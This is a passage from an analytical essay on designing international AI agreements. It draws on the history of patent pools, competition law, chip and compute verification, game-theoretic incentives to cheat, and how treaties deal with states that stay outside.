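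But the sewing machine patent pool also seems to have slowed progress. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2010) found that patenting fell while the pool existed, especially among its members, and that sewing speed, measured in stitches per minute, improved more slowly. Members paid lower fees than outsiders and faced less risk of a lawsuit, so new companies turned to inferior designs that the pool did not cover. This evidence comes from only one industry. The pool also ended in 1877 as its last important patent expired, so it is hard to tell how much of the later recovery came from the end of the pool.

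The American aircraft patent pool of 1917 began under government pressure. The Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held the main patents, and the threat of lawsuits discouraged other manufacturers just as the United States was entering the First World War. Congress set aside money to buy the patents or take them compulsorily, and within months the companies agreed to pool them. Manufacturers paid $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had received $2 million.

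Lampe and Moser cite a 1956 study by Floyd Vaughan, who believed that the aircraft pool "took away each member's incentive for basic inventions". That may be too harsh, since American companies built some of the world's best airliners in the 1930s, while the pool was still running. The pool is better evidence of how quickly a government can get rivals to share when it is their main customer and can take their patents anyway. The US government could put similar pressure on American AI companies, and China's government on Chinese ones, but no government can pressure both.

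### Does the prospect of a pool start a rush?

A company that expects a pool may hurry to own something that belongs in it. Dequiedt and Versaevel (2007), in *Patent Pools and the Dynamic Incentives to R&D*, modelled this with N firms, each working on a different essential invention. A patent earns v a year outside the pool and a larger amount, w, inside it. The first K firms to get a patent found the pool. Later firms can join, but the founders have the stronger bargaining position and pay them only v, keeping the difference. When the pool forms, a founder's place is worth:

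w/r + ((N − K)/K) × (x/(x + r)) × (w − v)/r

Here r is the interest rate and x is each remaining firm's chance of success per year. The first term is the income from the founder's own patent, and the rest is its share of what the founders will take from latecomers.

Suppose there are ten firms, the first five found the pool, membership raises a patent's income by half and the interest rate is 5%. Suppose also that research costs rise with the square of effort, and that without a pool each firm would have a 20% chance of success per year. Solving the model gives these levels of effort:

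| Stage | Research effort by each remaining firm (no pool = 1) |
|---|---|
| Race for the first patent | 2.6 |
| Race for the second | 2.8 |
| Race for the third | 2.9 |
| Race for the fourth | 3.1 |
| Race for the fifth | 3.4 |
| After the pool forms | 1.0 |

Effort rises as the remaining places in the pool run out, then drops back to where it would have been without a pool. The firms also spend too much, since an effort of about 1.3 would maximise their combined profits. A later version, *Patent pools and dynamic R&D incentives* (Dequiedt and Versaevel, 2013), found that firms try less hard if they expect the pool to admit nonessential patents too.

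Most of the rush comes from the founders' privileges. If the pool needed eight founding patents instead of five, effort would peak at 2.3. If it needed all ten, the founders would have no latecomers to exploit, and effort would never exceed about 1.3.

The profit-sharing pledges in the race models weaken the incentive to hurry, because they pay the loser however far behind it finishes. A pool of this kind strengthens that incentive, because it pays only firms that have invented something and pays more to those that arrive early. If an AI agreement offered membership to "any developer with a frontier model", every developer just short of the frontier would have a new reason to hurry. It would be safer to admit all developers that had passed a modest threshold by a date before the talks began, and to offer the same terms to those that qualified later.

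The contrast is probably smaller for AI than in the model. Without a pool, the model's firms do not compete at all, because each works on its own invention and one firm's success does not harm the others. AI companies are already racing, so the prospect of a pool might increase competition proportionally less.

### Evidence from twenty industries

In the 1930s, American regulators tolerated patent pools, hoping they would help the economy recover. In *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, Lampe and Moser (2013) studied pools from this period in 20 industries, from hydraulic pumps to furniture covers. Using 75,396 patent applications from 1921 to 1948, they compared 433 narrow technologies that had patents in a pool with 828 closely related ones that did not. Before the pools formed, patenting followed similar trends in both groups.

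After a pool formed, patent applications in the pooled technology fell by about 14% for each patent in the pool. The fall averaged 9% over the first five years and 17% after that. Almost all of it came from 38 technologies in which the pool had combined patents from different companies, where applications fell by 56%. Applications did not change significantly where all the pooled patents came from one company. Ending competition between rivals therefore seems to have slowed research more than pooling itself did.

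The evidence for a rush beforehand is much weaker. Patent applications rose by about 9% in the year before a pool formed, as Dequiedt and Versaevel's model would predict, but the rise is not statistically significant when two technologies with unusually many pooled patents are excluded. The average pooled patent was already 4.2 years old when its pool began, so most did not come from a last-minute rush. However, these companies may not have expected the pools, whereas AI companies would probably watch years of public negotiations.

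Fewer patents may not mean less progress, since companies in a pool have less need to file patents defensively. But defensive filing explains only a little of the fall, which was still 11% instead of 14% when Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. The history of colour film provides evidence that doesn't depend on counting patents. In the early 1930s, Kodak and Technicolor were each trying to replace Technicolor's expensive three-strip process with a single strip of film. They pooled their patents in 1934, and the work slowed. Court settlements opened up the patents in 1948 and 1950, and Kodak released such a film in 1950. The share of American films made in colour rose from 20% that year to 58% in 1954.

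The main objection is that these pools were often also cartels. Some divided up markets, and a furniture-cover pool filed its first lawsuit nine days after it formed. A modern pool under proper supervision might slow research much less, and studies of more recent pools have mixed results. Outsiders filed 97% of the patents in the study, so much of the slowdown may have come from the pools deterring them. An AI pool could hardly deter a Chinese laboratory that American courts cannot reach.

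### Pools that widen access

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid set up in 2010, has a different purpose. A drug company licenses a medicine to the pool, which then lets generic manufacturers make it for a list of poorer countries, usually for little or no royalty. The pool's *From innovation to access* reports that by the end of 2025 it had licensed 44 products from 22 companies, and its licensees had supplied 62 billion doses to 148 countries. In May 2026, Roche licensed a flu drug to the pool for 129 countries (Manufacturing Chemist, *Roche and MPP strike licence deal to unlock generic baloxavir access*, 2026). By late September, 11 manufacturers had signed up to make it (Santos, *MPP Signs Multiple Regional Agreements To Expand Access To Flu Antiviral Medicine*, 2026).

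A licence does not guarantee that anyone will sell the drug. Galasso and Schankerman (2022), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, followed 216 products in 177 countries from 2005 to 2018. Once a drug entered the pool for a country, the chance that at least one manufacturer held a licence there rose by about 66 percentage points, roughly a sixfold increase. The pool may have picked drugs that would have been widely licensed anyway, but the increase was still 60 points when they looked only at drugs the pool had wanted in 2010, of which it obtained 38.5%. The number of products reaching the market rose by only about 40%, partly because the licences cover a bundle of countries, including some where selling the drug is not worthwhile. The sales data covered only 32 mostly middle-income countries, so the effect in the poorest countries is unknown.

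Drug companies join the pool partly because it costs them little. They typically do no business in the countries concerned (CERDI 2026), and they keep their rich markets. Some commit even before launching a drug, as Merck and Pfizer did when they licensed their COVID-19 pills to the pool in 2021 (Shadlen 2022, *Accelerating pooled licensing of medicines to enhance global production and equitable access*). An AI company could similarly promise poorer countries cheap access to its next model before releasing it, but it would still keep the rich markets it is racing to win.

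### Why mRNA vaccines needed more than patents

In May 2020 the WHO launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool, which invited companies to share patents, data and manufacturing know-how voluntarily with any qualified producer. Pfizer's chief executive called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous", and none of the leading Western vaccine makers joined. The pool obtained a few licences from public research bodies, including the US National Institutes of Health, but its first complete vaccine came from a small Taiwanese company in 2023, after the emergency had ended. Unlike the Medicines Patent Pool, the COVID-19 pool asked companies to help competitors make their most profitable product while rich countries were still paying for it.

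Even free use of the patents would not have been enough. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company quickly produced a copy of its vaccine. A patent can list the fatty molecules that protect the mRNA, but a manufacturer must also learn to mix them the same way every time, find reliable suppliers and prove to a regulator that each batch is the same. After Moderna sent its know-how to the Swiss manufacturer Lonza, Lonza was making the vaccine's active ingredient within a year. Scientists at Afrigen in South Africa, working from public information without Moderna's help, made a small laboratory batch by early 2022 but still had no approved vaccine years later.

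The Medicines Patent Pool now handles know-how as well as patents. In November 2026 it signed a technology transfer agreement with a Belgian company and South Africa's national research council, according to Medicines Patent Pool's *News & Publications* (2026). Transferring know-how requires willing cooperation, because a court can order a company to license a patent far more easily than it can make the company's engineers explain what usually goes wrong.

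### What an AI pool would have to contain

Patents matter even less at the AI frontier than they did for mRNA vaccines. Most leading language models build on the transformer, a design that Google's researchers published in 2017 and Google patented, yet Google has not used the patent to stop its rivals. The leaders' advantage comes from unpublished training methods, experienced staff and enormous computing power. Patenting a training method would mean publishing it, and the owner could rarely prove that a rival had used it inside a private data centre. Pooling AI patents would therefore take away little of the leader's advantage and do almost nothing to reassure the follower.

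Pooling know-how would share something valuable but could help a rival catch up. The pool would also lack most of the features that make patent pools workable. An outside lawyer can read a patent and decide whether it is essential, but nobody can judge a secret without seeing it, and a member that has seen it cannot unlearn it. A grant-back rule, which requires members to share their improvements, would be very hard to enforce because a company could contribute last year's methods and withhold this year's. The company with the best secrets would have the most to lose by joining, like the owner of a valuable patent in a pool that divides royalties by the number of patents each member contributes.

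Training methods are also closer to substitutes than to complements. OpenAI and Anthropic can each build a frontier model without the other's methods, so a pool would not unblock either company. Pooling would mainly reduce what each gains by inventing a better method. That would serve the purpose of an agreement to slow the race, and the evidence from the 1930s suggests it could work. However, the shared know-how would immediately bring weaker members closer to the frontier, while the slowdown in research might take years to appear.

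A pool limited to safety methods is more promising. It could hold tests for dangerous abilities, ways to monitor AI agents, defences against misuse and reports of accidents. Many of these are complements, since a company that can test whether its model helps people make biological weapons still needs a test for cyberattacks. A company also loses few customers by sharing a test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A wider pool could extend this sharing to Chinese developers, who are not members.

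Members of a safety research pool might do less of this research themselves because they could rely on everyone else's. If pooling reduced safety research as it reduced patenting in the 1930s, the pool could make AI more dangerous. Companies have other reasons to do safety research, since a serious accident would hurt the company responsible most, but members should still have to commit a minimum share of their staff or computing power to it. Any developer that follows the safety rules should have access to the results, even if it has no frontier model, so that nobody has to race to qualify.

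### What competition law allows

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less, even if they believe the agreement serves the public. Lerner and Tirole explain that by 2008 American regulators accepted patent pools that contained only essential patents, let members license separately and had no side agreement to divide the market. European rules were similar and encouraged pools to have an independent expert decide which patents were essential. A pool of safety tests could probably meet such conditions if it was open to all developers on equal terms.

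A pool meant to improve safety can still break competition law. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls free of charge. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay those controls, and they settled that year without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could do the same by agreeing that no one needs to go beyond a shared set of safety tests. A pool's rules should therefore set a minimum standard and leave every member free to exceed it. Members should also not discuss prices, customers or product plans with each other.

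Agreements among companies to delay new models or share profits carry more legal risk than sharing tests. Delays directly limit what customers can buy. If two American companies promised each other 42% of their profits, they would have much less reason to compete, which is the aim of the agreement but also what competition law exists to prevent. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, as the MPEG-2 pool did, but its answer does not bind courts or foreign regulators. A treaty implemented through national laws would be a firmer basis, since a company is much safer if the law requires it to share or slow down than if it privately agrees to do so with its rivals.

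## Checking compliance and responding to a breach

A treaty can require companies to share or slow down, but each government still has to check whether the other side's companies comply. Inspectors could check most of the sharing with ordinary records and could probably spot a very large training project, but they would struggle to find a small hidden one. The most damaging breach would be easy to detect, because a winner with a decisive lead could openly stop paying.

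### What each side can see

A recipient can easily tell whether money has arrived or a model works, but not whether it got as much as the leader owed. Suppose a developer owes 42% of its profits, earns $100 billion and reports $60 billion. The recipient gets about $25 billion instead of $42 billion, and bank records don't reveal the shortfall. A leader that promised access to its best model could also share its second-best and reserve the best for its own research. To detect these breaches, the recipient would need audited accounts for the whole corporate group and a way to learn which models run in the leader's data centres.

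A promise to hold back is harder to check, because inspectors have to satisfy themselves that something is not happening anywhere. The same evidence often helps with both promises:

| Evidence | What it can show about sharing | What it can show about restraint | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and accounts | Whether the money arrived | Large purchases of chips or rented computing power | Profits recorded elsewhere; secret state funding |
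| Access logs | Whether the recipient could use the promised model | Whether a customer trained a model on rented computers | A better model that the leader keeps to itself |
| Computing facilities | Whether the leader runs undeclared models | Whether a large training run is under way | Small or disguised sites |
| Chip shipments | Whether promised chips arrived | Whether a member is building up capacity | Smuggled chips and old stocks |
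| Deployed products | Whether the leader sells something better than it shares | Sudden jumps in ability | Unreleased models; better algorithms |

Unreleased models and better algorithms are the most serious gaps in monitoring, because neither shows up in a developer's sales, and a better algorithm doesn't show up in shipping or electricity records either.

### How far verification has come

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Members would locate their existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what the chips do.

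Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals of this general kind. They expect monitoring to work at known sites, since inspectors who remained in doubt could shut down a whole facility. They also think members could track new chips, because few companies make them. Finding hidden chips is the first part to fail as the computing power needed for a breach falls.

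Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. A run a hundred times larger would take them nine or ten months. Public records also leave large gaps. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but it identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments with intelligence agencies could do much better. If members tracked every new chip, they would need to search for existing hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

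Research on algorithms is even harder to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and nobody could find every cluster of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger and more visible test.

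Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, and whistleblowers rank first among them for finding secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and some who know of a secret project might report it if they could expect a reward and asylum for their families. A US financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. There will be fewer potential whistleblowers as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

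*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though too labour-intensive for constant monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a newer method that checks a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Governments could try these methods under export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

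Every method has gaps, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for combinations of methods that cover each other's weak points. Even a good combination may not last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it could be very hard to keep highly capable AI from defeating the checks. In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on what the two countries could and could not verify together. Neither government has yet agreed to inspections.

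### When breaking the agreement pays

Inspectors don't have to catch every breach at once. They have to catch it before the cheater's head start is worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on AI chips with built-in, tamper-resistant verification, offer a simple way to work out when that is. Their calculation uses four quantities:

- C is the value of keeping the agreement, which they set at 1.
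- W is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- d is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe.
- q is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Keeping the agreement is then the better choice if:

W × (1 − d) × q < C

Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5, which suits a state that would like to win but mostly wants to keep what it has. They set d at 0.1, partly because the median researcher in a large survey gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. With those values, a state gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74%.

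The condition is correct, but they wrongly conclude from it that the agreement is stable for any value of q if d is greater than 1/W. Setting q to 1 in the condition shows that d must instead be greater than 1 − 1/W. If W is 4 and d is 0.3, the agreement would be stable under the printed rule, yet a side sure of winning would expect 2.8 from breaking it and 1 from keeping it. The mistake doesn't affect the 74% figure.

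To see the value of faster detection, suppose the two sides are evenly matched and each month a breach stays hidden adds five percentage points to the cheater's chance of winning.

| Value of winning (W) | Value of cooperating (C) | Cheating pays if the chance of winning exceeds | Longest a breach can safely stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 74% | 4.8 months |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 89% | 7.8 months |
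| 2.0 | 1.0 | 56% | 1.1 months |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 67% | 3.3 months |

A larger shared benefit therefore gives inspectors more time. But both sides can gain only if sharing creates something new, such as a medicine that each can use. Simply transferring money makes the recipient less likely to cheat but makes the giver more likely to do so.

The size of the transfer matters most when one side is ahead. Suppose W is 1.5, d is 0.1 and the agreement is worth a total of 2, which the two sides can divide as they like. Each must get at least what it would expect from cheating.

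| Speed of detection | Leader's chance of winning if it cheats | Follower's chance if it cheats | Share for the follower that keeps both honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 30% | 20% to 53% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 27% to 46% |
| Slow | 90% | 60% | None |

At medium detection speed, an equal split fails because the leader would expect 1.08 from cheating and only 1 from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that the follower could win over a reluctant leader with concessions, which here means accepting less than half. When detection is slow, no split works. These are shares of the agreement's total value, including safety, so they are not comparable with the shares of profit in the race models.

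A promise to pay the loser can encourage cheating. Suppose the winner owes the loser 0.3. A cheater that expected to keep the full 1.5 if it won, and still collect 0.3 if it lost, would break the agreement once its chance of winning passed 68%. Without the payment, that threshold would be 74%. A side that breaks the agreement should therefore lose its claim to a share.

### When the winner stops paying

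The largest payment falls due when the side that owes it has the least reason to pay. While the race is open, each side can respond to a breach by racing again, withholding technology or cutting off trade. Once one side has transformative AI and a lasting military and economic advantage, none of these responses would hurt it much. Even if the winner signed in good faith, its government may change, or may later decide that its own unemployed workers need the money more than a defeated rival does. A very rich winner might pay anyway, to keep its reputation or avoid trouble, but the side that is behind can't count on that. It can foresee a refusal years ahead, so it discounts the promise from the start and keeps racing.

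Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Aarne and Petrie similarly expect states that are falling behind to demand guarantees early, while they still have military and economic power to bargain with.

One remedy is a deposit in escrow, which a side forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the calculation above, a deposit worth 0.2 has the same effect as raising the value of cooperation by 0.2, so cheating is worthwhile only above 89% instead of 74%. But the winner must be unable to take the deposit back and must still care about losing it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine, which they could do because the money was in their own financial systems. The freeze did not make Russia stop. Transformative AI might be worth far more than $300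 billion, so no deposit that a government could afford is likely to deter cheating on its own.

Equity transferred in advance protects the follower against a company that doesn't want to pay, but the winner's government could still seize the shares or let the company move its best models into a new business. If each side owns shares in the other's developers, each can threaten to seize the other's shares in retaliation. That balance disappears when the race ends, because the loser's shares are then very valuable and it can retaliate only by seizing shares worth little.

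Placing computing sites in several countries gives the follower a stronger safeguard. If a third of the leader's best chips were in a neutral country, the host could cut the power if payments stopped. Aarne and Petrie describe a related idea in which chips need regular software updates signed by several governments. A government that had not received its share could refuse to sign, and the chips would stop or fall back to limited uses. Members could also divide chip production among themselves so that no side could build replacements alone. However, a side that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Better algorithms might also let a winner do without its foreign sites.

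Releasing benefits in stages limits what either side can lose at each step and lets each watch how the other behaves. Staging doesn't help at the last step, when the leader has nothing to gain by continuing. The follower will expect this, as it does with the cash payments in Stafford and Trager's model. The largest transfers should therefore come before the technology becomes decisive, even though the leader will then know less about what it is giving away.

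A follower that keeps its engineers, chips and laboratories can respond to a breach by resuming its own work, and this remedy depends less on goodwill than any other. Aarne and Petrie think this makes an agreement that only monitors chips more stable than one in which the chips themselves block forbidden work. If chips did block such work, a side that found a way round the blocks could race ahead while its rival's chips stayed locked. However, being able to restart quickly also makes it possible for a follower to cheat quickly, and if the agreement collapses, both sides will have large amounts of computing power ready for a dangerous sprint.

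Foreign computing sites and the ability to resume work seem the most useful of these remedies, because they depend on physical control rather than on a court. None of them would force a winner with a decisive lead to comply. A promise to share the benefits of winning is therefore believable only if the agreement also stops the leader from gaining such a lead, which means limiting the leader's development as well as the follower's.

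### Manage breaches or punish them?

Scholars disagree about whether punishment matters much for treaty compliance. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and more often fall short because the wording is ambiguous, the government lacks the money or staff to comply, or the required changes take time. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts, mainly because poorer countries could not collect the figures. Help suits such cases better than sanctions, and the same would be true for countries that struggle to run checkpoints under the Nagoya Protocol.

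They also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They expected states to be stricter about security, but found that states tolerated some breaches even there. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only at the edge of its territory. The United States protested for years and tied progress on later treaties to a solution, but never seriously tried to withdraw from the missile defence treaty. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

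Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may mean only that states promise little. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

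The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was much deeper than most arms agreements, and states broke it more. Two American aircraft carriers were built at nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Ambiguity can't explain these violations, because the ships were simply too big. But Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements had little enforcement, such as the American and Soviet missile cuts at the end of the Cold War. They doubt that these are fair examples, because the Soviet system was collapsing.

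Downs and colleagues are the better guide to the central promises of an AI agreement. Giving up a chance of transformative AI, or handing a rival a large share of the gains, is about as far as a state could depart from what it would otherwise do. A single secret training run might also change the balance of power, which the one misplaced radar did not. Chayes and Chayes are more useful for routine problems, such as late reports, disputed profit figures and ministries without enough trained inspectors. The agreement would not last long if members treated every accounting error as deliberate cheating.

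Both sides of the debate cite the rules on oil tankers, which combine the two approaches. For decades governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains ignored the limits because nobody could check. From 1978 new tankers had to have separate ballast tanks, which any port inspector could see, and almost every owner complied. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Drafters of an AI agreement could copy this by requiring visible equipment, such as approved chips in registered buildings, and refusing new chips to any member that lacked it.

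### Making suspension automatic

International law already lets a state suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, if another party commits a material breach. Getting anyone to act is difficult. Under the world trade rules in force until 1995, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling and any retaliation, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization reversed this, so retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects, including the country that won. But the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals panel, and from 2019 the panel had too few judges to hear cases, so a losing government could stall by appealing.

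The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly reversed the usual effect of the veto. If a party to the deal complained to the UN Security Council, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that a rule can restore sanctions without making powerful states apply them.

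Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept UN sanctions against itself. A more realistic rule would suspend a member's payments and access 30 days after it refused an inspection, unless both sides agreed to continue them. If the leader stopped sharing, the follower's promise of restraint would lapse on the same timetable.

Automatic rules need protection against false alarms. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of cheating members each year but also wrongly accuse 5% of honest ones. If one member in twenty cheats, half of all accusations will be false. Permanently returning to racing after the first accusation would destroy many agreements that both sides were keeping. A safer rule would suspend benefits at once, restore them with back payment if an inspection clears the member, and end the agreement only if the member refuses or fails the inspection.

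Benefits can be suspended only if the follower has not yet received them, but the leader must hand them over early to protect the follower in case the leader wins the race and stops paying. An escrow account could partly resolve this conflict. The leader would place all the promised shares in the account at the start, and the escrow agent would release a tenth of them each year that the follower passed inspection. A follower that cheated in the fourth year would lose the remaining seven-tenths, and a leader that pulled ahead would have no right to take any shares back.

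## Dealing with states that stay outside

An agreement can suspend payments to a member that cheats, but it has no such leverage over a state that never joined. An outsider can free-ride on restraint by enjoying the safety of a slower race while its own developers carry on as before. It can also free-ride on benefits by receiving shared money, models or research and giving nothing in return. Members can refuse to send an outsider money, but they cannot exclude it from the safety that their restraint creates.

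### Why large agreements come apart

Suppose five identical states each decide how far to hold back their AI developers. Each unit of restraint makes every state, including the one holding back, better off by 1. The state holding back also loses half the square of its restraint, so it loses 0.5 for one unit, 2 for two and 4.5 for three. A state acting alone stops at one unit. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to each other, so two members hold back by two units each, three members by three, and so on.

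| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | What a member gains by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | – |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | – | 4.0 |

If all five states join, each gets 12.5. A state that left would get 16.5, because the other four would still do better by keeping an agreement among themselves. Leaving becomes more tempting as membership grows, since each member has to hold back more and so gains more by stopping. Agreements between two or three states hold, though three only barely, and larger ones lose members.

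In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used costs of this shape to study climate treaties and found that when countries are identical, only agreements among two or three of them are stable, however many there are in total. In the five-state example above, three members achieve 45% of the possible gain, but with ten states they would achieve only 12%. Nordhaus concludes from this and other research that agreements without penalties for outsiders tend to be "either small or shallow".

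Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, traces the problem to threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose holding back costs a state 4 and gives each of five states 3. If all five hold back, each gets 11. If one leaves, it gets 12 and the other four get 8 each. Those four could threaten to abandon the agreement, but doing so would cut their own payoffs from 8 to 0, so the threat isn't credible. In the end, only two states hold back and the other three free-ride.

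The threat is believable when the members have little to lose. In another of Barrett's examples, 150 states can all cooperate, because each gives up 149 by holding back and gets 150 in return. If one left, the rest would gain nothing by continuing. But a treaty that brings each member a net gain of 1 is hardly worth negotiating. Barrett gets much the same result after assuming that states always keep the treaties they sign, as they are expected to under international law, because they can still choose not to sign.

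These results depend on the assumed costs and benefits. Karp and Simon (2012) identified conditions under which large agreements can hold even when the gains are large, and showed that lowering the cost of restraint can increase membership.

An AI race also differs from climate change in how other states respond when one leaves an agreement. The other members of a climate treaty would go on cutting emissions if Portugal left, but the United States would almost certainly start racing again if China left an agreement to hold back frontier AI. Free-riding is therefore less attractive to a close rival than the table suggests. It is more attractive to a state that is too far behind to alarm the leaders and could use the pause to catch up.

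### Benefits for members only

An obvious reward for joining an agreement is a benefit outsiders can't have. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and consider benefit-sharing and trade the most promising incentives.

A members-only benefit is worth only as much as it adds to what everyone can already get. If the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one, guaranteed access to the American model puts a member three months ahead of an outsider, and access to last year's model adds nothing. Members could agree not to release their models' weights, but a developer in a single outside country could undo much of the effect by releasing its own, and would win users by doing so.

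Computing power is easier to reserve for members because it depends on physical hardware, which can't be downloaded. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Payments, equity and a firm right to rent chips can also be withheld from non-members. For states without a frontier developer, these benefits would be better reasons to join than access to a model.

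Members should still share safety research with outsiders, since outsiders' unsafe systems would endanger members too. A state that pays nothing is not necessarily a free-rider. Nordhaus would excuse poor countries from a climate club's obligations until they reach middle income.

Sharing can also destabilise an agreement from within. Nordhaus imagines three states that divide a gain of 300 equally. If a majority can change the division, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then win over one of the others with a better offer, so no division lasts. Nordhaus's climate club avoids this problem by having no payments between members. An agreement built on benefit-sharing can't exclude transfers, so its members should write the sharing formula into the treaty and change it only by unanimous consent.

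### Waiting until the necessary states join

Few states want to hold back first and hope that others follow. In the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues modelled, the pledge binds nobody until every competitor has signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. A company can safely sign early, and has reason to if it prefers everyone joining to nobody joining.

With many parties, the all-must-join rule runs into Barrett's problem. Suppose four of the five states in the table have signed and the fifth refuses. Each of the four gets 4.5 if they keep to the rule and 9 if they go ahead without the fifth. The fifth state can predict that they will go ahead, so it expects 16.5 from staying out. The rule works better with two parties, because neither has much reason to hold back if the other doesn't.

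A list of required states also gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the 25 years after 1996, so the delay did less harm than it might have. But governments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, which makes an informal halt to testing easier to trust than a halt to AI training.

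A state that can block an agreement can also demand concessions for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only when countries responsible for at least 55% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had joined. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which obtained the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization before ratifying.

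The number of ratifications is a poor test of when an AI agreement should enter into force. Sixty countries can bring the Pandemic Agreement into force even if none of them makes vaccines. A threshold based on computing power would be better, but it would have to be high. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. The United States and its allies could therefore meet an 80% threshold without China. Only a threshold above 85% would require both countries to join.

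Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than they need to enter into force. This suggests that minimum-membership rules mainly reassure states that others will join too. If so, something else has to deter free-riders.

### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a penalty for staying out with a payment for joining. Members had to stop buying the restricted chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. A country outside the treaty could therefore expect to lose suppliers and export markets as more countries joined. Non-members could avoid the trade restrictions by showing that they kept to the same limits.

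China and India still held out until richer members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member state now belongs. The fund's listed budgets for 1991 to 2023 total about $5.3 billion, or $160 million a year. According to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*, members agreed on the largest budget yet, just under $1 billion, for 2024 to 2026.

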